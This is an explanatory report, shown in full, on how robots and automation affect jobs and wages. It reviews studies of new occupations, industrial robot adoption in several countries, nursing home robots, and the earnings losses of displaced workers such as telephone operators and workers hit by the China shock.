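A new title isn't always a new activity. Both teams tried to remove old jobs with new names. Lin excluded 310 titles from the 1991 list that the Labor Department had only renamed or recoded, and Autor and colleagues did not count "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already there. But "Sommelier" entered the census index in 2010, and people had been recommending wine in restaurants long before that. Often a new title means that a small trade has grown large enough for the bureau to list it. Counting titles also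 misses new work when a job changes completely but keeps its name.

Not all new work comes from machines. The index added tattooers in 1950 and conference planners in 1990, probably more because of taste and income than any invention. Autor and colleagues used changes in the age of the population to predict what people would buy, and found that occupations with rising demand gained new titles faster. This helps explain new kinds of work among practical nurses, housekeepers and waiters. Occupations exposed to competition from Chinese imports lost jobs and gained fewer new titles. Some of the 60 percent would therefore have appeared without automation, although machines are part of the reason people can afford services such as conference planning.

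New work often goes to different people from those who lost the old work. According to the MIT Stone Center, workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely, and more educated workers are more likely to hold it even within the same occupational category. An invention can also help one group and hurt another. For example, one patent for storing confidential information counts as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for billing clerks.

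New work is also often in a different city from the old jobs. Lin found that the highest shares of new work in 2000 were around Washington, San Francisco, Raleigh-Durham and Austin. *Technology Shocks and Urban Development* describes Rochester, New York, where Kodak cut its workforce by almost 80 percent between 1993 and 2006. Computers created plenty of work in those years, but mainly in cities whose workers already had the skills for it.

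New work tends to pay better. In 1940, people doing it earned about 6 percent more than similar people in older jobs in the same occupation. In the follow-up study, this premium shrinks as more people learn the skill, and it is four times as large when the new work comes from technology as when it comes from changing tastes or demographics. This supports the hopeful view of automation, at least for people who can retrain early.

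Eighty years is also nearly two working lives. Someone who lost a job at 45 in 2000 would have been 63 in 2018. By then, job titles added since 2000 accounted for about 10 percent of employment, by the more generous count. The other 90 percent was in older kinds of work, so most displaced people who found another job must have found it there. The 60 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to their prospects.

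The figure also leaves out the jobs that disappeared. Esposito and Zhang estimate that job titles added between 1990 and 2018 accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time jobs, while shrinking occupations lost 11.1 million. If occupations that grew more slowly than total employment also count as losing jobs, the losses come to 29.6 million, and new work only slightly exceeds them. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that neither calculation isolates the effect of machines.

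### Why job losses may show up first

Even if new work makes up for the work machines remove, it may come later. Esposito and Zhang, who work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train AI, offer an explanation. They write about AI, but the reasoning fits robots as well. A warehouse that already has customers can cut its staff as soon as the robots work. Someone starting a business that robots have made possible has to develop the service, test it and find customers before hiring many people. Until then the founders do much of the work themselves, and payroll statistics don't record it.

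Their historical evidence comes from census records of American firms during the spread of computers. Between 1978 and 1998, firms that already existed at the start lost a net 5.7 million jobs. Firms that opened in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people by 1998, or 42 percent of everyone on a payroll. Each year's new firms still had about 80 percent of their original jobs after five years, which is better than their reputation suggests. But these figures don't measure new kinds of work, because they include old occupations at new firms, such as waiters at a restaurant that opened in 1985.

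To connect this with automation, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries, using Autor and colleagues' patent measure. By 1982, older firms in industries with high exposure to automation patents (one standard deviation above the average) had fallen behind by 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment, while newer firms in those industries had gained less than 1 percent. By 1998, the shortfall was 9.4 percent and the gain was 5.9 percent, which fits the predicted order of losses first and gains later. However, both 1998 figures are smaller than their margins of error, so only the early losses are well established. Esposito and Zhang also state in their appendix that the data don't establish a delay of three to five years.

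The lag itself comes from a model. Esposito and Zhang suppose that AI becomes 50 percent more efficient and that starting a new project takes less effort, while existing businesses need time to expand. They then follow the total hours that people work for pay:

| How the improvement arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6% | About 3 |
| Over seven years | 0.23% | About 7 |
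| Over seven years, with new work reaching the statistics one to three years late | 0.6–1.0% | About 8 to 12 |

The last row illustrates Esposito and Zhang's warning that if official figures miss new work for a few years, a small dip looks up to four times as deep as it is and seems to last longer. Such delays do happen. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in 1910, but the index did not include airplane designers until 1950. However, Esposito and Zhang assumed a delay of one to three years rather than measuring it.

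The recovery dates also depend on assumptions. If existing businesses never expand, hours take 11 years to recover. If people choose to work much less as their incomes rise, hours don't recover within 25 years, although people consume more. In the sudden case, recovery takes three years, but real wages drop by 9 percent at the start.

Recent data can't yet test any of this. Up to early 2026, American industries more exposed to language models had not lost more jobs at existing workplaces, or gained more at new ones, than less exposed industries. Esposito and Zhang point out that this is consistent with either a slow transition or no effect at all. People could also use the idea of a slow transition to excuse job losses for years by promising that new work is coming, so the argument needs a deadline after which it counts as wrong if the work hasn't appeared. Esposito and Zhang's model suggests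 a deadline of about a decade.

### The jobs robots have created so far

Robots have already created some work directly. Technicians install and repair them. Fleet operators charge, clean and dispatch them. Remote operators watch through cameras and take over when a machine gets stuck. Other people produce training data by steering a robot through a task or filming themselves doing it. Some of these jobs have existed for decades; the census index has included "Controller, remotely piloted vehicle" since 1980. The Census Bureau doesn't count the people under each title, so the index can't show how many of these jobs exist.

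Some figures exist for the work of producing training data, but they cover AI in general and mostly concern software. Esposito and Zhang cite a New York Times report that one company pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. They estimate that such work equals tens of thousands of full-time jobs at average American pay. That is less than 0.1 percent of American employment.

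Jobs looking after robots are unlikely to replace the jobs that robots take. Suppose a warehouse replaces 100 workers with robots that need four technicians and six remote operators. If the robots needed 100 people at the old wage, the warehouse would have no reason to buy them. The price of the robots includes the wages of the people who build them, so the same limit applies to those jobs. Robots can add jobs when they do something nobody did before, such as sorting old landfills, because then even ten support jobs are a net gain.

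Recording training data is probably the least secure of these jobs, because a recorded demonstration, like the other data in Farboodi and colleagues' model, never wears out, while a repaired robot will break down again.

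## What industrial robots did to employment and pay

Installing and repairing robots employs few people, so the effect of robots on employment depends mostly on how many workers they replace and how much extra demand they create. Economists have tried to measure this by comparing regions, industries and firms that adopted many industrial robots with others that adopted few. In these studies, robots seem to have reduced employment in the United States, changed which jobs people had in Germany, and added jobs in Japan.

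### Measuring a region's exposure

Nobody counts the robots in each town. Instead, the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, surveys suppliers every year and publishes the number of robots in each industry and country. Researchers combine these figures with records of which industries employ people in each place. A place's exposure to robots is then a weighted sum:

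exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots the industry added per thousand workers)

Suppose 10 percent of a town's workers make cars, and car makers nationally added 20 robots per thousand workers. If the town's other industries added none, its exposure rose by 2 robots per thousand workers. This is a prediction, because it assumes that the town's car plants bought as many robots per worker as car plants elsewhere. (Some forecasts use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks that robots could do, which is a different measure.)

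Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) is the best-known study of this kind. Its measure of robot adoption leaves out the robots an industry needed just to keep pace with its own growth. If an industry had 10 robots per thousand workers and its output grew by 20 percent, the first 2 robots it added per thousand workers don't count.

A researcher who compared places more and less exposed to robots could blame robots for lost jobs and lower pay that had other causes. For example, if a car workers' union wins a large pay rise, the company may respond by both buying robots and moving jobs abroad. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore use robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden to predict adoption in the same American industries. A recession in Detroit can't explain why Swedish factories bought robots, so a trend that these countries share with the US probably reflects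 better technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo also use each place's mix of industries in 1970, before robots could have changed it.

The method would still give misleading results if something else had hit the same industries on both continents. Chinese competition is the obvious candidate, so Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for it. They also found that the places that later had high exposure weren't falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

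### The American results

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 19 industries and 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. Between 1993 and 2007, American employers added about one robot per thousand workers. Each additional robot per thousand workers in a commuting zone lowered the share of working-age people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots.

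In the car town, exposure rises by 2, so the employment ratio falls by 0.78 percentage points and wages fall by 1.54 percent. If the town has 100,000 people of working age and 60,000 of them work, it gains about 120 robots and loses about 780 jobs. Someone who would have earned $40,000 a year earns about $620 less.

That is more than six jobs lost per robot, only about a third of them in manufacturing. Most of the rest are in construction, shops and personal services, because people who lose their jobs or take a pay cut spend less locally. Displaced factory workers also compete for the jobs that remain. As Acemoglu told Brown in *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, "those workers go and take other jobs from lower wage workers."

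About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, and claims for retirement and disability benefits rose. Machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials did worst, but even people with master's degrees and doctorates didn't gain. Income other than wages didn't rise in the exposed places either, probably because many owners of the firms that bought or installed the robots live elsewhere.

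American industries that added more robots increased their output faster, but labour's share of that output fell. Each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a 0.8 percentage point drop in an industry's labour share between 1992 and 2007. The growth in output in these industries fits the abundance argument, but the fall in labour's share contradicts its prediction about how workers would benefit from that growth.

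### From local losses to national ones

Adding up the local losses would exaggerate the national loss. If robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, buyers in Florida benefit as much as buyers in Michigan, and shareholders across the country receive the profits. These gains support jobs in both exposed and unexposed places, so comparing the two misses them.

To account for gains that the local estimates leave out, Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model of trade between commuting zones. Based on outside evidence, they assume that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by about 30 percent, and that buyers switch fairly easily between goods from different places. They then set two remaining numbers, for how readily people supply labour and how readily suppliers provide robots, to match the local results. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment ratio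 by 0.2 points and wages by 0.42 percent, about half the local effect. This amounts to a loss of 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot.

These national figures are therefore calculated rather than measured, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about them. An earlier version of the paper (2017) gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages. The model also leaves out new tasks, and a comparison of places would not capture any new work that robots led to in other cities.

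The assumed saving of 30 percent helps explain why wages fall. In the task model's example, wages broke even at a saving of about 81 percent. By that standard, the industrial robots of this period were a so-so technology.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison, Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did over the same period. Their results therefore don't identify robots as the main cause of American factory towns' decline.

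### Results from other countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5 percent to productivity over 14 years. Robots also lowered prices, as the abundance argument predicts. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that wages rose and total hours of work didn't change significantly, although low-skilled and middle-skilled workers may have lost some hours. The productivity gain may not have lasted. Other economists who added more countries and extended the data to 2017 found a much smaller effect in the final decade.

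Graetz and Michaels compare industries, which partly explains why their results differ from the American study's. Their method can't detect losses at a shop when the factory next door lays people off, and most of the losses in the American study were of this kind.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), applied the American design to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. Germany added far more robots than the United States, about 4.6 per thousand workers in the average district. The robots reduced factory employment, but service firms, particularly those that serve other businesses, hired enough to make up for it. In the version with the most controls, one more robot per thousand workers changed total employment by 0.07 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.35 percent either way. This rules out a loss anywhere near as large as the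 comparable American one, which was about 1.6 percent.

The Japanese result is the most favourable to robots. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses data from 1978 to 2017 that include rob
prices. Welding robots became much cheaper, while assembly robots fell less in price, so car makers, who do a lot of welding, got a bigger price cut than electronics makers, who mostly assemble. When the price of an industry's robots fell by 1 percent, the industry used 1.54 percent more of them and employed 0.44 percent more people. Across regions, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 percent, almost entirely in manufacturing.

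High demand from a booming industry could also affect the price of its robots, which would confuse cause and effect. Adachi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the two industries that bought the most robots, cars and electrical machinery, and the result held.

Evidence from China looks more like the American results. Household surveys there suggest that people in places with more exposure to robots were less likely to work and earned less per hour, especially if they had little education. China has a larger share of routine factory jobs than rich countries, and more workers who would need training to do other work.

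| Study | Where and when | Total employment | Who gained or lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US, 1990–2007 | Fell | Factories, shops and builders cut jobs |
| Graetz and Michaels | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | No clear change in hours | Less-skilled workers may have lost hours |
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | No clear change | Factories cut jobs, services added them |
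| Adachi and colleagues | Japan, 1978–2017 | Rose | Factories added jobs |

### Why the countries differ

Robots' effects on jobs in the US and Germany differed more in services than in manufacturing. Services lost jobs in American factory towns and gained them in German ones. In manufacturing, the American estimates imply that each robot removed a little over two jobs. *German Robots*, an earlier paper by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, put the German figure at two, though the 2021 version describes German factory losses as about half the American ones.

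Unions may be part of the reason. Dauth and colleagues find that German job losses were concentrated in places where unions were weak. Elsewhere in Germany, firms tended to keep their existing workers, move them to other tasks and hire fewer young people. Workers who keep their jobs keep spending in local shops, so Germany may have avoided the further losses that followed layoffs in America.

Exports probably matter too. When a German or Japanese car plant uses robots to cut its prices, many of its new customers are foreign, and some of the workers who lose out work for rivals abroad. The German results barely change when Dauth and colleagues control for trade with China and eastern Europe, so they don't just reflect Germany's export boom. But that control wouldn't remove the sales that exporters won because robots had lowered their prices. If this explanation is right, other countries can't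 all copy Germany, because their exporters can't all take customers from one another.

A country that buys its robots from abroad loses welding jobs without gaining jobs making robots. Germany's exports of robots and related equipment, per worker, are more than six times America's. In a summary for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Adachi and colleagues point out that Japan started using robots unusually early and makes its own.

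Ageing is another possible explanation, and it favours Huang and Andreessen. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in other work that countries such as Germany and Japan adopted robots early because they were running short of middle-aged production workers. A robot that replaces a retiring worker displaces nobody directly, but it does remove an opening. In Germany, those who lost these openings were mostly young workers entering the labour market.

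Finally, the Japanese and American studies may be measuring different events. Robots can become cheaper or able to do more tasks, and in the task model only the second change takes work away from people. If a plant already has robots on its welding line and their price falls, nobody loses a task, but cars get cheaper to make and the plant may hire. Adachi and colleagues use price cuts to stand in for both kinds of progress, but their method may pick up more of the kind that doesn't take work away. When Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) applied the American regional method to Japan, they found no clear relationship between robots and total employment. Robots were still associated with more manufacturing jobs, however, so the difference in method explains only part of the gap between the two countries' results.

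We can't tell how much each of these explanations contributes. Germany and Japan both export heavily, build robots and have ageing populations, so we can't separate their effects by comparing a few countries.

### Firms that hire in industries that shrink

Studies of individual firms seem to favour the optimists. Researchers have followed firms that adopted robots in Spain (Koch and colleagues, 2021), France (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020), Canada (Dixon and colleagues, 2021) and Denmark (Humlum, 2019). *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) notes that these studies found that adopters' productivity grew faster than other firms' and that adopters also employed more people.

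Acemoglu and colleagues add the most recent evidence, from Dutch firms between 2009 and 2020. Compared with similar firms that bought no robots, adopters produced about 15 percent more and employed 4 percent more people, so they needed roughly 10 percent less labour for each unit of output. Their labour share fell by about 5 percentage points.

An industry can lose jobs even when every firm that adopts robots is hiring. Suppose firms A and B each employ 100 people and sell 1,000 pumps a year. A buys robots, cuts its price and does as well as the average Dutch adopter, so it now sells 1,150 pumps and employs 104 people. Buyers want only a few more pumps at the lower price, so total sales rise from 2,000 to 2,050. B's sales fall to 900, and it lays off ten people. The industry now employs 194 people instead of 200, a loss of 3 percent. Total sales would have had to reach about 2,110 to avoid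 a loss.

A researcher who compared A with B would find that A had pulled ahead by 14 workers, but ten of those 14 are people who lost their jobs at B, so the gap alone doesn't show that robots create jobs. This is a serious problem for firm studies in general, because adopters often harm the firms they are compared with.

Evidence suggests that firms cut jobs when their competitors adopt robots. Acemoglu and colleagues find this in the Netherlands and cite the French and Spanish studies for similar results. In France, rivals lost so many jobs that employment fell across the industry, as Brown also reports. Average pay rose at the competing Dutch firms, but the gains went to workers whose tasks robots couldn't do, probably because demand for them rose across the industry.

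If B is abroad, the home country's statistics include only A's four new jobs, so robots appear to create employment. The export explanation for Germany and Japan follows the same reasoning, which is why a good result for one country doesn't establish a good result for the world.

Another difficulty is that firms choose when to buy robots. Adopters tend to be more productive than other firms beforehand, and a manager who expects orders to grow has good reason to hire people and buy a robot. Few of these studies have anything like the European adoption figures to separate the effect of the robot from that of the orders. Some also define adopters loosely. The Dutch study counts any firm that has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots since 2009, though it gets similar results with other thresholds.

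The effect on jobs also depends on the kind of machine. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found job gains in France, even for unskilled production workers, and no harm to low-skilled workers in Finland. But these studies measured investment in industrial equipment or advanced machinery generally, not just robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise find no sign that computers or ordinary machinery reduced employment in American commuting zones. Most new machines seem to have helped workers or had little effect on them, and industrial robots look like an exception.

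### Robots in nursing homes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from factories. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021) described evidence from services as scant, especially from studies of individual employers. Nursing homes are useful to study because they need many kinds of physical work and often can't find enough staff.

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (2026), by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, examines robots in Japanese nursing homes. In an earlier working paper from 2021, the researchers used differences in subsidies across Japan to estimate the robots' effects. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a lighter workload.

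This supports Huang's claim that robots can fill gaps without displacing anyone. But the robots in these homes mostly help staff lift and monitor residents, and people still do nearly everything else. The result shows what happens when robots take over a few tasks in an understaffed job, and is a poor guide to the effects of a robot that could do most of a care worker's shift.

### Objections to the American estimates

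The American study has attracted the most criticism, partly because its results are the most alarming. The US added only about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, and it is hard to believe that they removed 756,000 jobs, as the local estimates imply. This is possible if each robot does the work of about three people and the affected towns then lose jobs in shops and construction. In that case, most of the estimated loss comes from falling local spending, an indirect effect that a government could partly offset.

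The car industry is a bigger worry because it used 38 percent of industrial robots, and differences in car-making jobs explain 67 percent of the variation in exposure between commuting zones. The estimated effect of robots could therefore really be an effect of Detroit's long decline. In response, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the effects of robots in car making and in other industries separately. One more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment ratio by 0.46 points if the robot is in car making and by 0.37 points if it is in another industry, a difference well within the margin of error. The estimated job loss is larger when they leave out the most exposed 1 percent of places, which include Detroit.

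Outside car making, the evidence that robots lowered employment is still good, but the wage estimates are much less precise, and in one of the main versions of the analysis the margin of error includes zero. The claim that robots lowered pay therefore depends more on car towns than the claim about employment does.

Critics can also point out that the estimated job loss is about 30 percent smaller if Acemoglu and Restrepo don't control for the share of people working in textiles, paper and printing. Including this control is sensible because imports and digital media were shrinking these industries even though they bought few robots. Towns that depended on them look like places where jobs disappeared without robots, so leaving out the control hides some of the robots' effect. The other controls hardly change the employment result, though together they reduce the wage effect by more than a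 quarter.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the period to 2014, the local employment effect shrinks from 0.39 to 0.25 percentage points, while the wage effect grows from 0.77 to 1.13 percent. They suggest that some people found work again as local wages kept falling. If so, robots did more lasting harm to pay than to jobs, and a study of employment alone would overstate the recovery.

A more technical objection is that the study has fewer independent observations than it seems to. It covers 722 commuting zones but only 19 industries, and two towns with many car plants will have good and bad years together. Treating them as independent evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their margins of error with a method that allows for this and found no systematic difference. Dauth and colleagues made a similar correction for Germany, where it usually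 widened the margins.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also had to estimate robot adoption in each American industry before 2004, the year those figures begin. They either scaled up the pattern from 2004 to 2007 or applied the national trend. Both methods gave nearly the same answer, but neither can show whether American industries adopted robots in a different order during the 1990s.

### What the average study finds

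In *Robots vs. Workers*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025) collected 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19. The average effect on both was close to zero, but the results were worse for the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled occupations.

Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, in *Robots and Wages* (2025), gathered more than 2,000 wage estimates from 53 papers and also found an average near zero. A review of 52 wage studies, which its researchers described in the technology magazine Stuff, had a similar result. Averages like these can mislead if journals prefer dramatic results. Guarascio and colleagues found signs that studies reporting wage losses were more likely to be published, but Jurkat and colleagues found little evidence of this. The average stays near zero after correcting for any such bias.

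These reviews are strong evidence that industrial robots did not cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence that they did no harm. If robots cut employment by 1.6 percent in one country and raised it by 2.2 percent in another, the average effect is close to zero even though neither country's effect is. The German result has the same problem within one country, because job losses in factories and gains in services cancel out.

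The average also combines answers to different questions. A study of adopting firms counts A's four new hires, a study of the industry counts the net loss of six jobs, and a regional study also includes any change in jobs at the café across the road. All three can be correct, but their average doesn't measure anything meaningful. The regional and industry results are more useful than the firm results to a government deciding what to do about robots, because they include at least some of the people who lost out.

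### The limits of evidence from fixed arms

All the factory studies cover roughly the same machine, the programmable arm. The International Federation of Robotics requires a robot to be "multipurpose", which means only that somebody can reprogram it from welding to painting, not that it can decide what to do next. The data also stop early, with the main American estimates ending in 2007, the German in 2014, the Japanese in 2017 and the Dutch in 2020.

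The US never had very many industrial robots, with about 1.4 for every thousand workers by the late 2000s. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that if the stock quadrupled between 2015 and 2025, the national employment ratio would fall by another percentage point. Growth was slower than that, at least at first. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of robots per 10,000 American industrial workers rose from 149 in 2014 to 255 in 2020. At a pace that quadruples the number in ten years, it would have reached about 340 by 2020.

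Industrial robots also need specialists to install, program and maintain them, which accounts for about two-thirds of their cost. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a shortage of these specialists keeps robots from making goods much cheaper, which limits the productivity effect. A general-purpose robot that learned a task by watching someone do it would need far less of their help. It could lower prices much more than industrial robots did, and workers would benefit as customers.

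But most of the economy did not use fixed robot arms. A German school-leaver who couldn't get a job in a car plant could work for a logistics or cleaning company, because no robot could do that work at a reasonable price. General-purpose robots are meant to do those jobs, and none of these studies covers a country that had such robots.

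## What happened to the workers who were displaced

A town's employment can recover even if the people who lost their jobs never do, because newcomers may fill the new jobs. Regional averages don't show this, so some economists follow individual workers for years and compare them with similar people who kept their jobs or faced less automation.

### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, Americans made telephone calls through an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators, and for some it was a career. Every new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so the switchboards became harder to run as the network grew. AT&T, which owned most of the network, began adopting dial telephones. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the call.

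The change to dial telephones is unusually easy to study because most cities switched all at once, within minutes, and similar cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't get it until March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) uses company records and old newspapers to date the change in cities of up to 100,000 people. By 1940, 261 of about 2,850 such cities had switched. When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell almost immediately by 50 to 80 percent.

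Feigenbaum and Gross first looked at women who were already operators in 1920 or 1930. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find about 27,000 of the operators in the next census. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and compared both groups with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

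The switch made operators who had been over 25 about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain. Those who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less. The census didn't record income until 1940, so we don't know what most of these women earned. Of 78 displaced operators in a government survey, 18 were back with the telephone company after a year, 33 had other work, and the rest, more than a third, were in neither group.

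The next generation did much better. When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of operator jobs eliminated equaled 0.66 percent of its young white American-born women, yet the share of these women with a job hardly changed. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as much as operator jobs, or waitresses, which paid less. The youngest were more likely to end up in the lower-paid work.

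This is the clearest case of automation that hurt the workers it displaced without reducing employment in the long run, but the long-run finding is less certain than it looks. The estimated change in young women's employment is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. That margin is slightly larger than the job losses, so the estimate alone can't rule out that no new jobs replaced the lost ones. Wages didn't clearly fall either, but the data are consistent with a change of as much as 10 percent.

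Feigenbaum and Gross also looked for the source of the new jobs. The productivity effect can't explain them, because telephone charges usually rose after the switch and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. These small benefits make dialling a so-so technology. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. This supports the reinstatement effect, since employers seem to have found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired.

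Employers didn't do this everywhere. In the cities the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch, and factory towns, where most jobs went to men, also did worse. The displaced group was small too, and offices were expanding at a time when no machine could do a secretary's job.

### Automating firms and shrinking occupations

Modern pay records let researchers measure the losses in money. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) studied Dutch firms whose spending on outside automation services jumped to at least three times its usual share of costs. This spending covers self-service checkouts and warehouse systems as well as robots. They followed workers who had been at the firm for at least three years and compared them with similar workers at firms that automated at least five years later.

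Workers at the automating firms lost 1 percent of their previous annual pay in the first year and 3 percent in the fifth. Their losses over five years totaled 10 percent of one year's pay, or about €4,000. The final version of the paper, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), puts the total at 9 percent. Benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the loss, even in the Netherlands. Recent hires lost nothing, and neither did workers at firms that invested in computers.

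This loss is an average over everyone who worked at the firm, and most of them kept their jobs. If one worker in ten bore all of it, each of them would have lost a full year's pay. Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to time out of work, because daily pay didn't clearly fall. Their figures don't quite support this, since workers spent only about 13 extra days out of work over the five years, which is at most 5 percent of one year's work. Small pay cuts probably account for some of the rest. The comparison also misses anyone who lost a job at a competing firm.

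In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), Edin, Evans and colleagues followed Swedes for much longer. They added up the earnings from 1986 to 2013 of people who in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank by at least a quarter, judging mainly by American data. These workers earned about 5 percent less in total than people of the same age, sex, education, income and location in other occupations, and about 2 percent less than people in similar occupations and industries. Over 28 years, the loss came to between seven and 17 months' pay.

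The lowest-paid third of workers in each shrinking occupation lost 8 to 11 percent, or two to three years' pay. A simple economic model predicts that the best workers would lose the most, because the best typists, for example, won't all be equally good at something else. Edin and colleagues suggest that good workers find new jobs more easily, so they lose less when they change occupation.

Sweden may be a favourable case because its unions have generally welcomed new technology and its government spends heavily on retraining. However, the researchers found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise. They argue that their figures overstate the loss, because technology probably raised the earnings of their comparison group.

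### Mass layoffs and recessions

People who lose their jobs in a mass layoff earn much less in the years that follow. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American social security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who had been in their jobs for at least three years. Over the next 20 years, those laid off when unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' pay, and those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years' pay. These totals discount later losses at 5 percent a year, and are equivalent to earning about 11 percent and 22 percent less, respectively, in each of the 20 years.

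A firm may cut jobs because of machines, imports or bad management, so these figures don't measure the effect of automation. They show what can happen to workers when a firm lays off many people at once, and how much more those workers lose when few other employers are hiring. Huckfeldt, in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, argues that losses are larger in recessions partly because employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards, so some people who would have got a skilled job in a good year have to take worse work.

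| Study | Who lost out | Compared with | Period | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum and Gross | US telephone operators over 25 | Operators in cities without dial, and similar women nearby | 10 years | 7 points less likely to be working |
| Bessen and colleagues | Dutch workers at automating firms | Workers at firms that automated later | 5 years | 9–10% of one year's pay |
| Edin and colleagues | Swedes in shrinking occupations | Similar Swedes in other occupations | 28 years | 2–5% of all earnings |
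| Davis and von Wachter | US men in mass layoffs | Similar men who kept their jobs | 20 years | 1.4–2.8 years' pay |

Only the last of these studies is limited to people who lost their jobs, which explains some of the difference. The rest is probably due to how the jobs disappeared. An occupation can shrink through retirement and reduced hiring, while a mass layoff leaves hundreds of people looking for similar work in the same town in the same month.

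### Why workers recover slowly

Workers' earnings fall after job loss partly because their skills are tied to their occupation. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skills employers ask for in online job advertisements to measure how fast each occupation was changing. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. A machinist who loses a job may find that other machinist jobs now require programming. Without that skill, the machinist has to take a lower-paying job that uses the old skills.

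Many displaced workers don't move to places with more jobs. They may have a working spouse, children in school or parents to look after. If a town loses its main employer, house prices tend to fall, so selling a home may not raise enough to buy one where there are more jobs. Local shops and builders also lose business, as happened in the American towns most exposed to industrial robots.

### The China shock

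The best-measured case of displacement is the rise in American imports from China, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Acemoglu, Autor and three coauthors estimated that these imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and other local businesses.

In a 2014 study, Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Jae Song followed individual workers from 1992 to 2007. Over that period, people who began in an industry with high exposure to Chinese imports earned nearly half a year's pay less in total than similar people who began in an industry with low exposure. High earners mostly moved to other industries and lost little, while low earners lost much more.

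By 2019 the affected places had more jobs than before the shock, but a smaller share of their adults were employed. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two coauthors showed in 2025 that the new jobs went mainly to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived, many of them women, immigrants or graduates. Most of these jobs were in lower-paid services such as shops and health care, and few former factory workers got them. People also became less likely to move into or out of these places. As with the telephone operators, the next generation found work, but this time the older workers' losses were large enough to hold down local employment rates for two decades.

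A robot shock could be milder than an import shock. Imports often closed whole factories, whereas a factory that installs robots stays open, keeps some of its workers and still pays local taxes and suppliers. Its owners are also more likely to live in the same country, where the government can tax them.

Displacement by robots could also be worse than displacement by Chinese imports. The imports affected certain kinds of manufacturing, so displaced workers could at least look for jobs in warehouses, shops and hospitals. General-purpose robots might do those jobs too. The damage would be less concentrated in particular towns, but workers would have fewer unaffected places to move to. The growth of Chinese imports also levelled off after about a decade, while robots could keep improving.

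Industrial robots and Chinese imports have affected mostly different places so far. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that exposure to one was only weakly correlated with exposure to the other.

### Health and voting

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the year after a layoff, their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than that of similar men who kept their jobs. The gap later narrowed, but if the smaller gap lasts, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. This evidence is fairly strong because the study followed individuals, but it covers layoffs in general, not specifically those caused by automation.

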